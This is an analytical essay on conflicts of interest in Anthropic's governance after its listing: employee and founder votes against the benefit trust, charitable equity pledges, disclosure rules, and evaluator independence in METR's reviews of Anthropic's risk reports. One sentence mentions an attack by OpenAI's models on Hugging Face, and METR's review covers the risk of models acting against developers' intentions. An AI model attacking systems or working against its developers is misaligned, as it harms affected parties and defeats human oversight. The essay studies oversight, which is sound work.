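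Suppose there are 12 billion Class A shares, a rough guess based on the size of the Class N holdings. The founders own about 1.7 billion. If staff turned all 2.9 billion of their options and awards into shares, the two groups would hold 38% of Class A, or about 19% of the general vote. Adding the founders' special 50.1% brings the total to 69%, enough for any simple majority but far below the old 85% threshold. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic must have either lowered that threshold or given Class E a separate vote on the trust.

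A separate vote is the more natural explanation, because otherwise there would be little reason to create a class that votes on a few matters and excludes the founders. A separate vote would also make the employees' consent necessary, so it could protect the trust from the founders as well as help the founders overrule it. The amount of protection depends on the majority required. This table assumes that all 5,300 employees cast one vote each.

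| Share of employee votes needed | Employees who must agree | Employees who can block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 2,651 | 2,650 |
| Two-thirds | 3,534 | 1,767 |
| 85% | 4,505 | 796 |

A determined minority in the research and safety teams might be able to save the trust under an 85% rule, while under a simple majority they would need to persuade people across the company. But if staff were as united as OpenAI's were in 2023, when 96% signed the same letter, all three thresholds would be easy to reach.

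Mowshowitz's reading of who takes part is plausible, but it does not establish how far their power extends. "Overrule" could mean ending the trust, replacing trustees or taking away its right to elect a majority of the board, all of which differ from reversing a single decision by the trust's directors. KSL reports that Anthropic also planned for the possible loss of the trust's special share, and that directors would then still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. However, those provisions require balancing, and a board chosen by people with large holdings might strike a different balance.

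### A dispute over a delayed release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready for sale. Its safety tests give worrying results, and the four directors elected by the trust want six more months of testing. The other three want to release the model now. Investors expect the delay to cut the share price by 10% from the $83 listing price.

| Group | Approximate stake | Loss from a 10% fall | Formal power |
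|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | None | None | Elect and remove four directors |
| Seven co-founders | $140 billion | $14 billion | Decide the general vote, which fills three seats |
| Other employees | $232 billion | $23 billion | Class E matters, plus votes from any Class A shares |
| Amazon and Google | $420 billion | $42 billion | No general vote |

The average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper, and each founder about $2 billion. The trustees would lose nothing. The four directors might lose something, because they may hold equity even though the trust that elects them doesn't.

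The board votes four to three to delay the model's release. Shareholders and employees don't vote on the release, because Delaware law generally leaves business decisions to the board. The founders can pass a shareholder resolution asking for a release, but it normally can't bind the directors on a business decision. The founders also can't remove the four directors, because only the trust can.

An empty seat among those the trust fills could matter more in this dispute than the whole Class E vote. If one were empty, as in October 2026, the vote would instead be three to three. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With about $2 billion at stake, he would have had one in Thompson's sense. But his shares alone would probably not have been a legal conflict under Delaware's PBC statute, so he could still have been allowed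 to decide.

With a full board, opponents of the delay could first try to persuade the trustees to replace one of their directors. If that failed, they could turn to the override that Mowshowitz describes. The founders would have to agree among themselves, and enough employees would have to join them to meet whatever threshold applies. Shareholders also need notice and information before a vote, so a six-month delay might be nearly over by the time they voted.

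Many employees who wanted the model released might also refuse to weaken the trust permanently for six months' sales. But the opponents might never need to hold the vote. If the trust's directors expected to lose it, they could shorten the delay to save the trust, much as OpenAI's board gave way before the threatened mass resignation took place. The possibility of an override would then have changed the outcome, even though the trustees kept all their formal powers.

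One employee's vote, like a signature on a staff letter, would barely affect her own wealth. If it changed the chance of ending the delay by 0.02 percentage points, it would be worth about $880 to someone who stood to lose $4.4 million. Self-serving judgment would probably matter more, since staff who had just heard that a delay would cost them millions might find the safety team's evidence less convincing.

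Amazon and Google would have other ways to apply pressure. Google agreed to fund Anthropic partly on the condition that it met revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Zinner puts the funding still available after the listing at $10 billion. A delay that made Anthropic miss a target could put this money at risk. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The formal rules suggest it could, as long as the trust keeps its seats filled and its directors are willing to use that authority.

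Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue without any such dispute. It says in its prospectus that it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. These decisions show that its leaders will accept some cost, but management made them, so they don't show what would happen if the trust's directors imposed a cost that the founders and most of the staff opposed.

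### Votes without a claim on profit

Investors can gain votes by buying Class A shares, but they can't buy Class E stock because only employees receive it. An activist fund that wanted to end the trust would have to persuade employees instead of buying their votes. If Anthropic gives each employee the same number of votes, an employee also can't gain influence by keeping more stock.

Class E might encourage employees to reduce their conflict of interest. In an ordinary company, an employee who sells her Class A shares loses a vote with each one. At Anthropic, she could sell every vested share, put the money into an index fund and keep her Class E vote. She would then have much less financial stake in how she votes, though she would still have her unvested awards and her salary.

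Most Class E holders are far from that position. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, is an employee and not a co-founder, so he is in the group that receives Class E stock. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) reports that he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each on 27 November and sold them the same day for about $75 million. He still directly held about 2 million shares, including some stock units, and 11.1 million options. These were worth almost $1.2 billion at $90 a share, so a 10% fall in the price would cost him nearly $120 million on paper.

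Rao's case shows why someone whose vote carries no claim on profit can still have an enormous personal interest in the result, though it doesn't show how Rao would vote in a dispute. Separating votes from profit prevents people from using wealth to buy votes, but wealth can still influence how people vote.

A Class E system of one vote per person also changes which employees have the most influence. In a general election, a manager who owns $100 million of Class A shares has 100 times as many votes as a new researcher who owns $1 million. Under the Class E system, they would have one vote each. Both would still gain from a higher share price, and if the researcher has no other savings, her smaller stake could matter as much to her as the manager's does to him.

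### Employees as a check on the trustees

The trustees need some check because they choose their own successors, serve without a term limit and answer to no electorate. If they became careless, or a faction took over the trust, the people harmed would have little chance to remove them. An outside party might need the power to step in, and employees have several advantages over shareholders in that role.

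Employees know far more than the trustees about what happens inside the company. They see unreleased models, failed tests and arguments about deadlines, while the trustees depend heavily on what executives and directors tell them. The current trustees include a global health leader, a national security specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's researchers could notice if the trustees misunderstood a technical danger, including by underestimating it.

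Employees also care about more than the share price. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they face their colleagues' judgment of how they voted. The older override gave a large role to investors, who owned shares mainly to make money. If employees have taken over that role, the conflict of interest may be weaker than before.

Letting founders and employees together overrule the trustees still creates a stronger conflict of interest than a trust that nobody with equity can override. Anthropic intended the trustees to be "financially disinterested", but the override gives the final decision to people who together own about $370 billion of the company, even when a safety decision would be expensive and the trustees' independence would be most useful. Founders and employees would also lose money from the same delay, so requiring both groups to agree is a weaker safeguard than it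 seems.

Employees also depend on the founders, who include their most senior managers and can influence promotions and future stock awards. Staff may hesitate to oppose them even in a secret vote, and more so if managers can see the results. Like the workers in Pagano and Volpin's model, Anthropic's staff could act as management's "white squires" by helping it defeat an outside body that threatened the value of their shares.

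The argument from inside knowledge also weakens as the company grows. A safety researcher may understand a troubling test result well, but a salesperson or recruiter may know no more about it than a trustee does. If every employee has one vote, the people with the most relevant knowledge could be a small minority. They would have power only if the threshold were high enough for a minority to block a change.

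Employee votes are easier to defend as a veto that stops the seven very wealthy founders from removing a safeguard than as a way to help them remove it by overruling the trustees. The same Class E vote may do both, and a high threshold would favour the veto.

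## Equity pledged to charity

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares. Each would lose about $2 billion on paper if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%. A founder who plans to keep a fifth of the money has less to gain personally from a high share price. But the price also affects how much they can give, and a committed donor may care about that a great deal.

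### The co-founders' pledge

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropic causes, a total of about $112 billion at the listing price. They could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants.

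*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges have no legal force, and the founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give. A founder who backed out would face embarrassment but probably wouldn't be sued.

The wording of the promise also varies. In June, Fortune (2026) described a pledge to donate 80% of the founders' wealth, but the prospectus refers to 80% of their equity in Anthropic. A pledge of wealth would cover $224 million of the $280 million, before tax, that each founder made in the offering. A pledge of equity might cover none of it if the founders count only the shares they held after the sale.

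Most of the founders' shares will stay locked up until the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results or until November 2027, whichever comes first. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

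### Staff donations and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches their gifts of equity. It adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. An early engineer who pledges 10,000 shares at $83 gives up $830,000 before tax, and charity gets $3.3 million.

Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. Anthropic would then give 2.3 shares for each employee share, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher matching rate. The company pays the match in Class N stock, which has no general vote. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective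 investors a large non-cash expense for its giving.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Neither Canelakes nor AsiaOne reports whether an employee can withdraw a pledge before then. An employee can't take back shares once she has put them into a donor-advised fund.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a fund of its own and put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company, worth $70 billion at the listing price. The fund is a wholly owned limited liability company, not a charity. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this structure so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups such as workers who lose out because of AI.

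Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving. It has also said it will publish more about the fund's governance, but has not given a timetable for distributing the money. An owner can normally rewrite the rules of a company it wholly owns, so the ban on political spending is probably easier to change than the legal limits on a charity would be.

| Arrangement | Who can still change their mind | Who chooses the recipients |
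|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | Each founder | Each founder |
| Staff shares already in a donor-advised fund | Nobody | The employee recommends; the charity running the fund has the final say |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, within any limits it has accepted | Anthropic |

The fund can also grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported as the $83 offer price. At $124.50, the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion and the extra 2% about $42 billion. A 50% rise in the price could more than double the fund, to almost $148 billion. Even directors who wanted none of this money for themselves would have a public-spirited reason to want the price to reach $124.50.

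### What a founder keeps and what a founder gives

A co-founder's 240 million shares were worth $19.9 billion at the listing price. If the co-founder gave away 80% of them, the gift would be 192 million shares, worth about $15.9 billion, and the co-founder would keep 48 million, worth about $4 billion. Each $1 rise in the share price would then add $192 million to the value of the gift and $48 million to the co-founder's private wealth.

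The case for the pledge is that it cuts the founder's selfish interest by four-fifths. Without it, each $1 on the share price would have been worth $240 million to the founder personally, and a 10% fall would have cost them $2 billion. With the pledge, the same fall reduces their private wealth by only $400 million. The pledge could also remind the founder, in a hard decision, that they won't keep most of the money.

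Whether the selfish interest shrinks that much depends on how people value money. If each doubling of wealth matters equally and the founder has no other savings, the pledge makes no difference, because a 10% fall in the price takes a tenth of the founder's private fortune whether that fortune is $20 billion or $4 billion. Neither loss may matter much, since someone with $4 billion can already buy almost anything, but in that case the founder's selfish interest was weak before the pledge too.

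Donors run out of uses for charitable money much more slowly than for personal money. Suppose a health charity can save one life for every $5,000. A $1 rise in the share price would then fund enough work to save 38,400 lives. The best programmes couldn't spend $16 billion at that rate, so suppose instead that the last dollars save one life per $50,000. The $1 rise would still save 3,840 lives. A founder who has no personal use for more money may care a lot about saving them.

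A pledge can therefore replace a fairly weak selfish wish for a high valuation with a strong moral one, which may be harder to guard against. An employee who notices that she is thinking about her own payout knows she should discount it, but she may see no reason to discount the thought of sick children her donation could help. If her job is to judge whether a model is safe, the size of that donation is still a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, however good the cause.

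An altruistic founder also has to count the people whom a dangerous model could harm. If a six-month delay cuts the share price by 10%, the founder's gift shrinks by $1.6 billion, enough to save about 32,000 lives at $50,000 each. But if the model could contribute to a disaster that kills 100 million people, a delay that lowers the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.03 percentage points saves more lives on average than the smaller gift loses. A founder who cared only about money would have no reason to count those deaths, so founders who pledge their equity could well be more cautious.

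Nobody can measure a change of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of a disaster, so the founder has to rely on judgment. Hopes for the gift could easily bias that judgment, much as the students' roles biased their guesses in Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment.

### Pledges, transfers and sales

How much of this interest remains depends on what the founder actually does with the shares.

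| Step | Who owns the shares afterwards | Does the founder's own wealth still depend on them? | Does the amount for charity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The founder | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer to a donor-advised fund | The charity running the fund | No | Until the charity sells |
| Immediate sale for cash | The buyer | No | No |
| Gift of shares to an independent body | That body | No | Until it sells |

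An immediate sale weakens the conflict most, because the founder then has cash to give away later, and its value doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. But the lock-up prevents a sale for now, and giving shares directly usually avoids the capital gains tax that a sale would trigger. Selling eighty percent of the seven founders' holdings would also put about 1.35 billion shares on the market, compared with the 980 million sold in the public offering.

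A founder who donates shares to a donor-advised fund gives up ownership but keeps a strong influence over the grants. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the charity running the fund could hold the shares for years. If it does, a founder who cares about the grants still wants the share price to rise.

A gift to an independent body goes further, since the founder no longer picks the recipients. According to AsiaOne, Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake in 2025 into a nonprofit they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. It isn't clear how independent of them the nonprofit is. If it kept the shares, it gains when Anthropic's share price rises, as the OpenAI Foundation gains from its stake in OpenAI.

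None of these steps necessarily reduces a founder's power over Anthropic, because founders keep their say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares.

### Recipients who judge AI companies

Donating Anthropic shares to an organisation that tests Anthropic's models can create a conflict of interest, unlike donating them to a malaria charity, which has no role in judging the company. People who became rich working at an AI company and who worry about AI are quite likely to fund that kind of testing.

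Suppose an evaluator with a small budget expects a gift of 120,000 Anthropic shares next spring, worth about $10 million, and is about to publish a critical report on one of the company's models. If the report lowers the share price by 1%, the gift loses $100,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the annoyed donor cancels a revocable pledge, the expected loss grows by another $500,000. In this example, the donor's reaction is a larger financial risk to the evaluator than the fall in share price. The evaluator also has a pending payout, much like an employee waiting for a tender offer.

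Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna formed, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Money from early investors in Anthropic therefore helped support an organisation that was investigating Anthropic's main rival. The couple had already given up their personal stake in Anthropic, and the grant is no evidence that anyone influenced Redwood's findings. But anyone judging the investigation's independence would have reason to ask about the funder's interests as well as Redwood's.

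Stan ties the next wave of AI safety funding to the AI companies' stock-market listings. TechCrunch estimates that, at Anthropic's listing price, the staff pledges and the company's match would be worth about $66 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, they would receive $660 million, 18 times the Redwood grant. Some of these groups could come to depend on donations from the staff of a company they evaluate, even if they refused money from the company itself.

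The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a policy that AI companies should use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", but critics think it is too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that they exchange staff with the industry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their ties to the movement.

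The forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing. But in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If so, an evaluator could meet the standard while being funded by gifts from a large Anthropic shareholder. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which the funding links alone can't prove. The gap in the rules still matters, because a conflict of interest can exist even if it doesn't distort the results.

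Donors can also be friends of the people they fund. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them, and named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an example. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR staff's friends at Anthropic may now have millions of dollars to give away, which makes them potential donors to METR or to the organisations around it.

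A similar question could arise for Anthropic's own trust. Its trustees own no equity in the company, but Lichtenberg notes that the chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. If, hypothetically, founders or staff gave shares to that charity, Shah would be no richer, but the charity would benefit from a higher share price. A rule against owning shares therefore doesn't cover every financial interest when so many shares are going to charity.

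Donations to political groups raise a different problem, because the rules these groups push for can affect the donor's business. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes this as policy spending, not charity, and it is separate from the Public Benefit Fund. Safeguards could protect the public and also burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. The fund's ban on political giving doesn't cover founders' and staff's own money. A founder who sold shares could therefore pay for the same kind of campaign, though that might not count towards the 80%.

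## What is disclosed about staff holdings

US disclosure rules exist mainly to protect investors and donors, so they cover people who control an organisation or might trade on inside knowledge, and leave out most of those whose job is to judge whether a model is safe. For example, outsiders can look up how many Anthropic shares the company's finance chief sold in November 2026, but not what the people who wrote its latest risk report own.

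### Directors and executives of a listed company

A listed company must publish the shares beneficially owned by its directors, its top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock. A beneficial owner is someone who can vote or sell a share, even if it is registered in another name. The published figures include shares that a person could acquire within 60 days but omit awards that vest later.

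Suppose an executive has 500,000 shares, 2 million vested options, and another 6 million options that vest in equal monthly steps over three years. About 333,000 of those 6 million will vest within 60 days. The table would show roughly 2.8 million shares, a third of what she holds or expects to receive.

The rules on executive pay fill part of this gap. A company must itemise the pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other highest-paid executives, and list their outstanding awards with vesting dates. Some smaller companies and some younger ones can disclose less, but Anthropic didn't tick the box for either category in its October filing, so the fuller rules should apply to it.

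Related-party rules cover deals worth more than $120,000 between the company and a director, an executive, a 5% owner or a close relative of one of them, if that person has a material interest in the deal. A large contract with a supplier that a director partly owns could fall under these rules, but shares in a rival that does no business with the company would not.

Directors, senior officers and owners of more than 10% must also report their holdings when the company lists, and report most trades within two business days. The public learned of finance chief Krishna Rao's $75 million sale through this reporting. Each quarter, the company must report which directors and officers have adopted plans to sell shares on a preset schedule, and how many shares each plan covers. Directors and officers must also file a notice, called Form 144, if they plan to sell more than 5,000 shares or $50,000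 of stock within three months. But the notice is due only when they place the order, so it gives the public little warning.

A prospectus must also name existing owners who sell in the offering. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders sold, so outsiders would have learned the size of Chris Olah's stake even if he had not been an executive. Benjamin Mann didn't sell, so this rule didn't require the company to disclose his stake.

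### Other staff, private companies and nonprofits

An ordinary Anthropic employee would appear in the ownership table only if they held more than 5% of the voting stock. If there are about 12 billion Class A shares, 5% is 600 million shares, worth $50 billion at the listing price. For everyone below that level, the company publishes only totals, such as the number of options outstanding and their average price.

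Under the usual rules, Anthropic will also have to publish the total annual pay of its median employee, probably for the first time in 2028. That figure will include stock awarded during the year, but not shares built up over earlier years.

OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish any of these reports. Outsiders know that Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion and Ilya Sutskever's about $7 billion because both men testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. If OpenAI goes ahead with its listing, it will have to publish its draft prospectus at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. The prospectus should reveal the holdings of its directors and top executives, but not those of its researchers.

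The OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, files a yearly tax return called Form 990, which anyone can read. The form lists the directors and what the charity and related organisations paid them. The charity must also state whether it has a written conflict of interest policy and whether directors have to disclose their interests every year. Federal tax law doesn't require such a policy, and what directors disclose under one can stay private.

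A separate schedule covers certain loans, grants and business deals between the charity and its insiders. A director's small stake in a company that sells chips to OpenAI would not normally appear there. The information can also be old, since a charity can file its 2025 return as late as mid-November 2026.

| Person | What an outsider can learn | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic director or top executive | Holdings, most trades and preset plans to sell; full pay for the top five executives | Stakes in rivals |
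| Other Anthropic employee | Company-wide totals | Personal holdings, vesting dates and sales |
| OpenAI executive or employee | What the person volunteers or a court brings out | Nearly everything else |
| OpenAI Foundation director | Pay, some insider deals, whether a conflict policy exists | Most personal investments |

### People who judge safety

A safety researcher's shares can matter when she signs a risk assessment, publishes a paper or advises a government, but she can usually do each of these without disclosing them.

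California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and to describe the role of outside evaluators, but not to state what the assessors own. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors to declare competing interests, but many safety papers appear as preprints or on company websites, where no editor checks for a declaration.

When a researcher advises the government, her duty to disclose her holdings depends on her formal role. If she joins an agency, even part-time, federal ethics rules apply to her. If she sits on an advisory committee as a representative of her industry, they generally don't, because the government expects her to speak for that industry. A witness before a House committee has to list federal grants and money from foreign governments, but not her shares. If she briefs an official by phone, she may not have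 to file anything.

An employer's name gives readers only part of what they need to know about a researcher's holdings. Most people can guess that an Anthropic researcher owns Anthropic shares, which is the best defence of this system. But the name doesn't show whether her stake is a few unvested units or a co-founder's $20 billion, or whether she is about to sell. If a former employee kept her shares and now works at a university, her employer's name doesn't indicate the holding at all.

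### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses the chance that its models could cause or contribute to a catastrophe. The nonprofit METR has reviewed parts of them. After its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR's reviews of the August report came out just before the listing:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
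|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report |
| 20 October | METR's review of the section on misalignment, meaning the risk that models act against their developers' intentions |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first public prospectus |
| 5 November | METR's review of the section on automated research, and its own assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists, and staff can sell their first shares |

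Anthropic's employees therefore held about $232 billion in equity that did not yet have a market price while outsiders were reviewing the company's report on its own risks. The timing shows that the employees were exposed to a conflict of interest, but not that their equity influenced the report or the reviews.

In a disputed passage in the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than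 two".

The wording mattered because readers could take "less than two" as reassurance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

It isn't obvious which wording a shareholder would prefer. Faster research should lead to better products and might raise the share price, but it could also bring expensive safeguards or unwelcome attention from regulators. Someone who planned to sell in November might see this differently from someone who had to hold until 2027. Knowing the writers' stakes would help readers decide how closely to check the wording, though it wouldn't settle whether the wording was fair.

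Redactions raise the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable, since such details could make AI more dangerous in other hands. But the details are also commercially valuable, so a shareholder would have a financial reason to remove them too. Readers would need to know who approved the redactions and what stake they held in Anthropic.

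METR, by contrast, doesn't take money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction, though it makes significant use of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell model use. For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

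An evaluator can have a financial interest without owning any shares. Bak-Coleman points out that one of the November assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but answered "No" to the question in AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, about working for the company at the same time. That answer can be accurate, because the question covers only current jobs. But Anthropic's average employee holds $44 million of equity, so a job offer there could be worth more than any shareholding an evaluator is likely to have.

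Evaluators also depend on the company for access, and the terms changed during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November, METR had the right to disclose any redactions by Anthropic and say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

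Between the publication of the two reviews and the listing, Anthropic already had a stricter rule for outside evaluators than for its own employees. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's employees, who write the reports that METR reviews, are paid largely in Anthropic equity.

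Outside review partly addresses that problem. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue that people outside a company may doubt an internal review and are more likely to trust an independent one. But the October review relied solely on the internal version of the risk report. Evaluators in such a review can criticise the reasoning, but they depend on insiders to include the important facts.

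### Shares in a former employer

AI researchers often move between the leading companies and can keep their vested shares when they leave. Jacob Coxon still owned OpenAI equity while he worked at Anthropic. Nobody has published how common this is. The ownership table in Anthropic's prospectus covers only Anthropic stock, so an executive could hold a large stake in OpenAI that the table would not show.

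A stake in a rival can strengthen or weaken a conflict, depending on the question. Take a researcher with $10 million of Anthropic shares and $6 million of OpenAI shares:

| Effect of her findings | Change in her wealth | Without the OpenAI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic falls 2% and OpenAI rises 1% | −$140,000 | −$200,000 |
| Anthropic rises 1% and OpenAI falls 2% | −$20,000 | +$100,000 |
| Both fall 2% | −$320,000 | −$200,000 |

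Her OpenAI shares give her less reason to favor one company over the other. If she finds a flaw in OpenAI's model, she no longer profits from publishing it. But the shares also give her more to lose from anything that hurts the whole industry, such as evidence that governments should slow it down. A reader of her work on regulation would want to know about both holdings, but a statement that she works at Anthropic reveals only one.

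People who leave a company and then evaluate it can have a similar conflict. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the recent job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote an evaluation of the same model for the nonprofit Transluce. Neither example shows that the researcher owned OpenAI equity. The checklist has no specific question about past work, though people often get such equity from past work.

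AI companies can also hold stakes in each other's evaluators. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### Thresholds in medicine and government

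Medicine and government have dealt with these questions for much longer, and their rules are often stricter. The table includes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can be sold, because doctors who test new drugs are probably the closest match to people who test AI models.

| System | Smallest interest covered | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journals that use the standard international form | Any related stock or options in the past 36 months | Readers |
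| FDA rules for clinical investigators | More than $50,000 in a listed sponsor; generally any stake in an unlisted one | The drug company and the FDA |
| Open Payments, the US database of payments to doctors | Payments of about $13 each, or $135 in a year; stakes in unlisted companies | Anyone |
| Financial reports by senior federal officials | Assets worth more than $1,000 | Anyone, on request |
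| Federal rule against acting on one's own investments | More than $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter; any stake in an unlisted one | The agency |

Journals also ask about the recent past. The general science journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months, and Bak-Coleman writes that every conflict of interest policy he has read sets a look-back period. AEF-1's employment question has none, although AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the medical editors' policy.

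Several of these rules treat unlisted shares more strictly, partly because their value is hard to check. A federal adviser who owns $10,000 of Anthropic stock could work on a contract with Anthropic, but an adviser with $10,000 of OpenAI stock would need a waiver to work on a contract with OpenAI. For work on rules that affect a whole industry, the exemption rises to $25,000 in any one listed company and $50,000 across all of them.

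Copying the medical disclosure rules would miss most AI company staff. Open Payments excludes payments to doctors employed by the drug company, as well as ownership of listed shares. The FDA asks companies to identify which investigators are their employees, but doesn't require details of their shares. Medical regulators mostly worry about doctors who seem independent but aren't. They treat disclosing the job as enough for employees, whose loyalty is obvious.

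Everyone knows who pays a safety researcher at an AI company, but the public relies on her findings much as patients rely on a doctor's, and outsiders often can't repeat her tests. If she held $10 million of Anthropic shares, she could leave them out of a risk report. She would have to disclose them if she published in a medical journal, and if she were a senior federal official, she would report them in the $5 million to $25 million band.

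The federal rules have a privacy exception that could suit AI companies. Most part-time advisers report their investments confidentially to an ethics official, who checks them against the adviser's work. This keeps the adviser's finances private, but outsiders have to trust the official's judgment.

### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in glass jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for accurate guesses. Advisers could study the jar closely before suggesting a figure to an estimator. Some advisers earned more if their estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more if the estimator guessed high. Half of the estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses were told about that incentive.

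| How advisers earned money | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, by another $4 on average. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below it, compared with $3.35 among those who didn't know. But the extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the extra exaggeration, so disclosure raised their guesses. Estimators earned less when the conflict was disclosed, and advisers earned more.

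The researchers give two reasons why advisers might behave this way. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that a listener who has been warned is to blame if he is misled. The second reason is more worrying in the case of a safety researcher, who could sincerely think that disclosing her shares in one line had dealt with the problem.

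Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people trusted conflicted advisers less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to follow their advice, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when the disclosure came from somebody else or when people could decide in private. Someone who reads a risk report at home should therefore feel little of this pressure, while a director who hears the same findings from a colleague in person might feel a lot.

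The coin experiment differs from a risk report because its advisers were strangers to the estimators and nobody could punish them for exaggerating. In a similar experiment, Church and Kuang (2009) let estimators impose sanctions and found that disclosure combined with sanctions reduced the bias. AI researchers have reputations to lose, and METR can check at least some of their evidence.

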